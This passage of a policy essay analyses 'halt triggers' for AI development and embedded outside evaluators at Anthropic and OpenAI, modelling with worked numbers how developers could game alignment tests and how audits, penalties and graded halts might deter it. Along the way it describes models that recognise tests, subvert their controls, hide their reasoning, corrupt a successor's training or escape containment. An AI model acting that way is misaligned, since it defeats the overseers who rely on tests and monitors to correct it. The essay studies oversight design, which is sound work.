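| Separate penalties for faking | Only through law | The companies' accord with the White House has no legal force |

The trigger lacks one protection, a test that the model can't recognise, and the Volkswagen case showed that this gap is serious. Evaluators can narrow it by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its simulated coding tasks, but they can't yet show that a model mistakes such a test for real work.

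### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that such evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

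Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers, but even these may not be enough. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them. Evaluators at AI companies can investigate and publish, but the company decides whether to halt.

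The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, doesn't change this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have its own controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common auditor or single testing method, and the companies will meet to work out standards themselves.

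Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out the idea. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started to give METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio,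 need the company's permission to publish.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In the study of China's air monitoring stations, cities seem to have won over the operators by giving them other contracts, which supports the evaluators' argument.

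OpenAI's version is narrower. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, it named four assessors:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests or internal use reveal such attempts, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out.
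- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire will study the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

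The terms differ between assessors. METR sets its own priorities within the run it is examining, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed in October. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security, technical or intellectual property grounds, and it selects the employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

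In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the four groups good choices but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. According to Apollo's account of its rights, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

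Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety programme; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her criticism and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

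For a halt trigger, OpenAI's control over interviews matters more than its right to ask for redactions. Readers can see that a passage is missing from a report, especially when the assessor may explain the gap, but nobody outside knows about an interview that never took place. Similarly, an auditor of police files can't find a crime that a clerk refused to record.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator where to look.

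Evaluators also need enough staff to use their access. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers and significantly worse in judgement. An evaluator who used a company's own model to read its records would also depend on the company for analysis as well as access.

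The Gujarat trial suggests a way to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' money. A public body could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them at random. But Gujarat had several audit firms to choose from, while few groups can assess the most advanced AI models. One of them, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What an audit would change

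The simple model of a school facing a pass mark can show what a developer would do if evaluators sometimes caught faked improvement. D is now the gap between an AI model's current score on an alignment test and the pass mark. As before, x is real improvement, y is gaming, and a larger k makes gaming easier.

Now add an expected penalty f for each unit of faked improvement. This is the chance that an evaluator discovers it, multiplied by the penalty if that happens. If the chance is one in five and the penalty is 15 per unit, f is 3. The developer's total cost is

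x²/2 + y²/(2k) + fy

The lowest-cost way to pass is to do both kinds of work until one more unit costs the same either way, which happens when x = y/k + f. Since x and y must add up to D,

x = (D + kf)/(1 + k) and y = k(D − f)/(1 + k)

This holds while f is below D. Once f reaches D, gaming no longer pays and all the improvement is real. With D = 6 and k = 2, the results are:

| Expected penalty (f) | Real improvement (x) | Gaming (y) | Cost of passing | Developer who would lose 10 by a halt |
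|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Passes |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 9.7 | Passes |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 15 | Accepts the halt |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 18 | Accepts the halt |

Without an audit, the developer who would lose 10 by a halt passes at a cost of 6, and two-thirds of the improvement is fake. With the same pass mark and an expected penalty of 3, passing costs 15, so the developer accepts the halt. The developer switches from passing to accepting the halt at a penalty of about 1.1. A developer who would lose 20 by a halt passes in every row, but the audit makes more of the improvement real.

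The formula for x is a weighted average of D and f, so a developer who passes makes at least f units of real improvement, however easy gaming becomes. At k = 8, a developer could pass with only 0.7 units of real improvement if there were no audit. An audit with an expected penalty of 3 would raise that to 3.3. Rule-makers who don't know how easily a developer could game their test therefore have a good reason to spend money on the audit.

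The penalty would also give developers a reason to undermine the audit. A penalty of 3 raises the first developer's loss from 6 to 10, so that developer would gain by spending up to 4 on removing or weakening the evaluators. The developer who would lose 20 from a halt sees its loss rise from 6 to 15, so blocking the audit is worth up to 9. Raising the loss from a halt can therefore move the corruption that Campbell described from the test to the people who check it.

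The model assumes that developers know which of their improvements are fake, but they may not. If an AI model has learned to recognise tests, its developer can fake an improvement by accident. Punishing only deliberate faking would give developers a reason not to find out, while punishing every false pass would give them a reason to check but would also punish some honest developers for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. Gujarat's accuracy bonus for auditors needed no proof of intent. A rule-maker could similarly impose a modest charge on developers for a wrong result, and a much heavier penalty for hiding evidence.

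### False alarms and graded steps

A trigger will sometimes stop a developer whose model was sound. Suppose evaluators carry out 1,000 reviews across the industry, and the model is seriously misaligned in 20 of them. A strict test catches 90 per cent of those cases but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other 980. There would be 18 justified halts and 49 mistaken ones, so 73 per cent of halts would be mistakes. If each halt stops training for six weeks, the mistaken ones would stop it for 294 weeks in total.

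Developers could then argue, with good evidence, that the trigger is usually wrong. The easiest concession would be a looser threshold. Suppose it cuts false alarms to 1 per cent but catches only 60 per cent of misaligned models. An alternative is to keep the strict test, stop for one week after an alarm, and continue the halt only if a separate check confirms the result. In the table, that check confirms 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of false ones.

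| Design | Misaligned models caught | Missed | Mistaken six-week halts | Weeks lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 18 | 2 | 49 | 294 |
| Looser threshold | 12 | 8 | 10 | 59 |
| Strict alarm, then a separate check | 16 | 4 | 5 | 74 |

The looser threshold removes four-fifths of the lost time but quadruples the number of misaligned models that get through. The separate check saves nearly as much time and lets through half as many misaligned models as the looser threshold. It works only if its errors differ from those of the first test. If both tests use the same badly built scenario, the check will confirm the same false alarms, and a model that hides its behaviour may pass both.

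The argument over false alarms depends on how common misalignment is. If 200 of the 1,000 models were misaligned instead of 20, the strict test would produce 180 justified halts and 40 mistaken ones, and the developers' complaint would be much weaker. Nobody knows the true figure, so both sides could defend their position with the same test results.

False alarms would also give developers a reason to test less. A sound model that goes through ten independent reviews during training, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 40 per cent chance of at least one. With two reviews, the chance is about 10 per cent. The rules for the trigger would therefore have to set the number of reviews in advance, or careful developers who reviewed their models more often would also have to halt more often.

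Graded steps could follow the two-stage test. An alarm would stop the affected training run, a confirmed finding would stop all training of more capable models, and outside evaluators would have to approve the restart. A short first step is easier to enforce. Gujarat's regulator rarely threatened to close plants that were only slightly over the limit, and a government might be just as reluctant to stop a large company's most important work because of one ambiguous result.

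With graded steps, a rich developer could accept a series of one-week stops as an ordinary cost. Several alarms within a set period should therefore lead to the longer halt, even if no single one is conclusive. Random false alarms would add up too, so the number of alarms allowed before the longer halt has to depend on how many reviews the model has had.

### Tests or incidents

A trigger based only on tests of finished models would come too late for some of the worst risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also cause harm inside the company before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors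 cover every use of the model. Apollo promotes itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 2026 incidents mostly happened during training or testing, which is consistent with its argument.

Incidents are harder to fake than test scores because other people may notice them. Preventing an incident is also useful in itself, whereas a good score on an invented dilemma is useful only if the behaviour carries over to real situations. But a developer with poor monitoring will know of fewer incidents, so it would look the safest under a trigger based on the number reported.

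The parties would also disagree about what to count. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A trigger would need a definition of what counts that is precise enough for the state and the company to apply it to the same 80 incidents and mostly agree.

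Opposed interests protect the consumer price index, and they could help protect a halt trigger too. A state that is suing a developer has a reason to look for incidents the developer did not report. Rivals have a similar reason if only the developer with the misaligned model must halt. Under a joint halt, rivals would lose too, so they might prefer not to expose a concealed problem.

A workable trigger could use both tests and incidents as evidence. Tests would look for problems before they cause harm, and an incident that the tests had failed to predict would lead to a review of the tests as well as the model. A developer who reported an incident promptly could face the first step, while one who concealed it could face the full halt plus a penalty. Most failed indicators had no separate penalty for faking or never enforced one.

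### Publishing the rule and hiding the scenarios

The Federal Reserve had to choose how much of its models to reveal. That choice is easier in one respect for a halt trigger, because its rule and its test scenarios can be separate documents. Governments could publish a rule stating what counts as a sign of misalignment, who decides, which work must stop and what allows it to restart. Developers could then challenge the rule before it applied to them.

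Evaluators could keep each scenario secret until they had used it, then publish it so that the developer and other researchers could point out faults. This would expose an unfair scenario after one use. Secrecy matters more here than in banking because a published scenario can end up in the next model's training data.

This would be expensive, because evaluators would have to keep writing new scenarios. Keeping the scenarios secret inside the company would also be hard, because testing an unreleased model normally means using the developer's computers, which may store a copy. The evaluators would need control over those records, or a rule against training on them and some way to check that the developer had obeyed it.

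### Whether a gamed trigger is better than none

Even without an audit, the developer in the model makes 2 units of real improvement before passing. If it would otherwise have made none, the trigger has helped despite the gaming. English hospitals gamed the four-hour rule, but the rule probably still saved lives. A trigger could similarly force useful work, as OpenAI's September pause did.

Unlike a shorter hospital wait, which helps the patient, a model's refusal to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test benefits nobody in itself. Accepting some gaming is therefore easier to justify when the trigger is based on real incidents, because a developer who strengthens containment only to avoid a halt still makes an escape less likely.

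A pass could also do harm by leading the developer, its customers or a regulator to drop other precautions. If those precautions were worth 3 units of improvement, losing them would outweigh the trigger's 2 units of real improvement and leave everyone 1 unit worse off than without the trigger. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing their stress test until shortly before the government had to rescue them.

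A trigger might stop people from looking for bad news. thezvi has observed that the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often reveal things that embarrass the companies. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, a discovery would have hurt its reputation somewhat but wouldn't have obliged it to halt. Nobody knows whether it would have searched as thoroughly under a binding trigger. If companies responded to a trigger by writing vaguer reports and searching less, the public could end up knowing less than it does now.

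Two rules would reduce these risks. First, the search for incidents should be compulsory, with outside evaluators choosing which records to examine, so that a developer can't avoid a halt by not looking. Second, a failed test should be able to stop training, but passing should not let the developer drop any other safeguard. Developers would still have a reason to game the test, but if they succeeded, the monitoring, the containment and the outside evaluators would still be in place.
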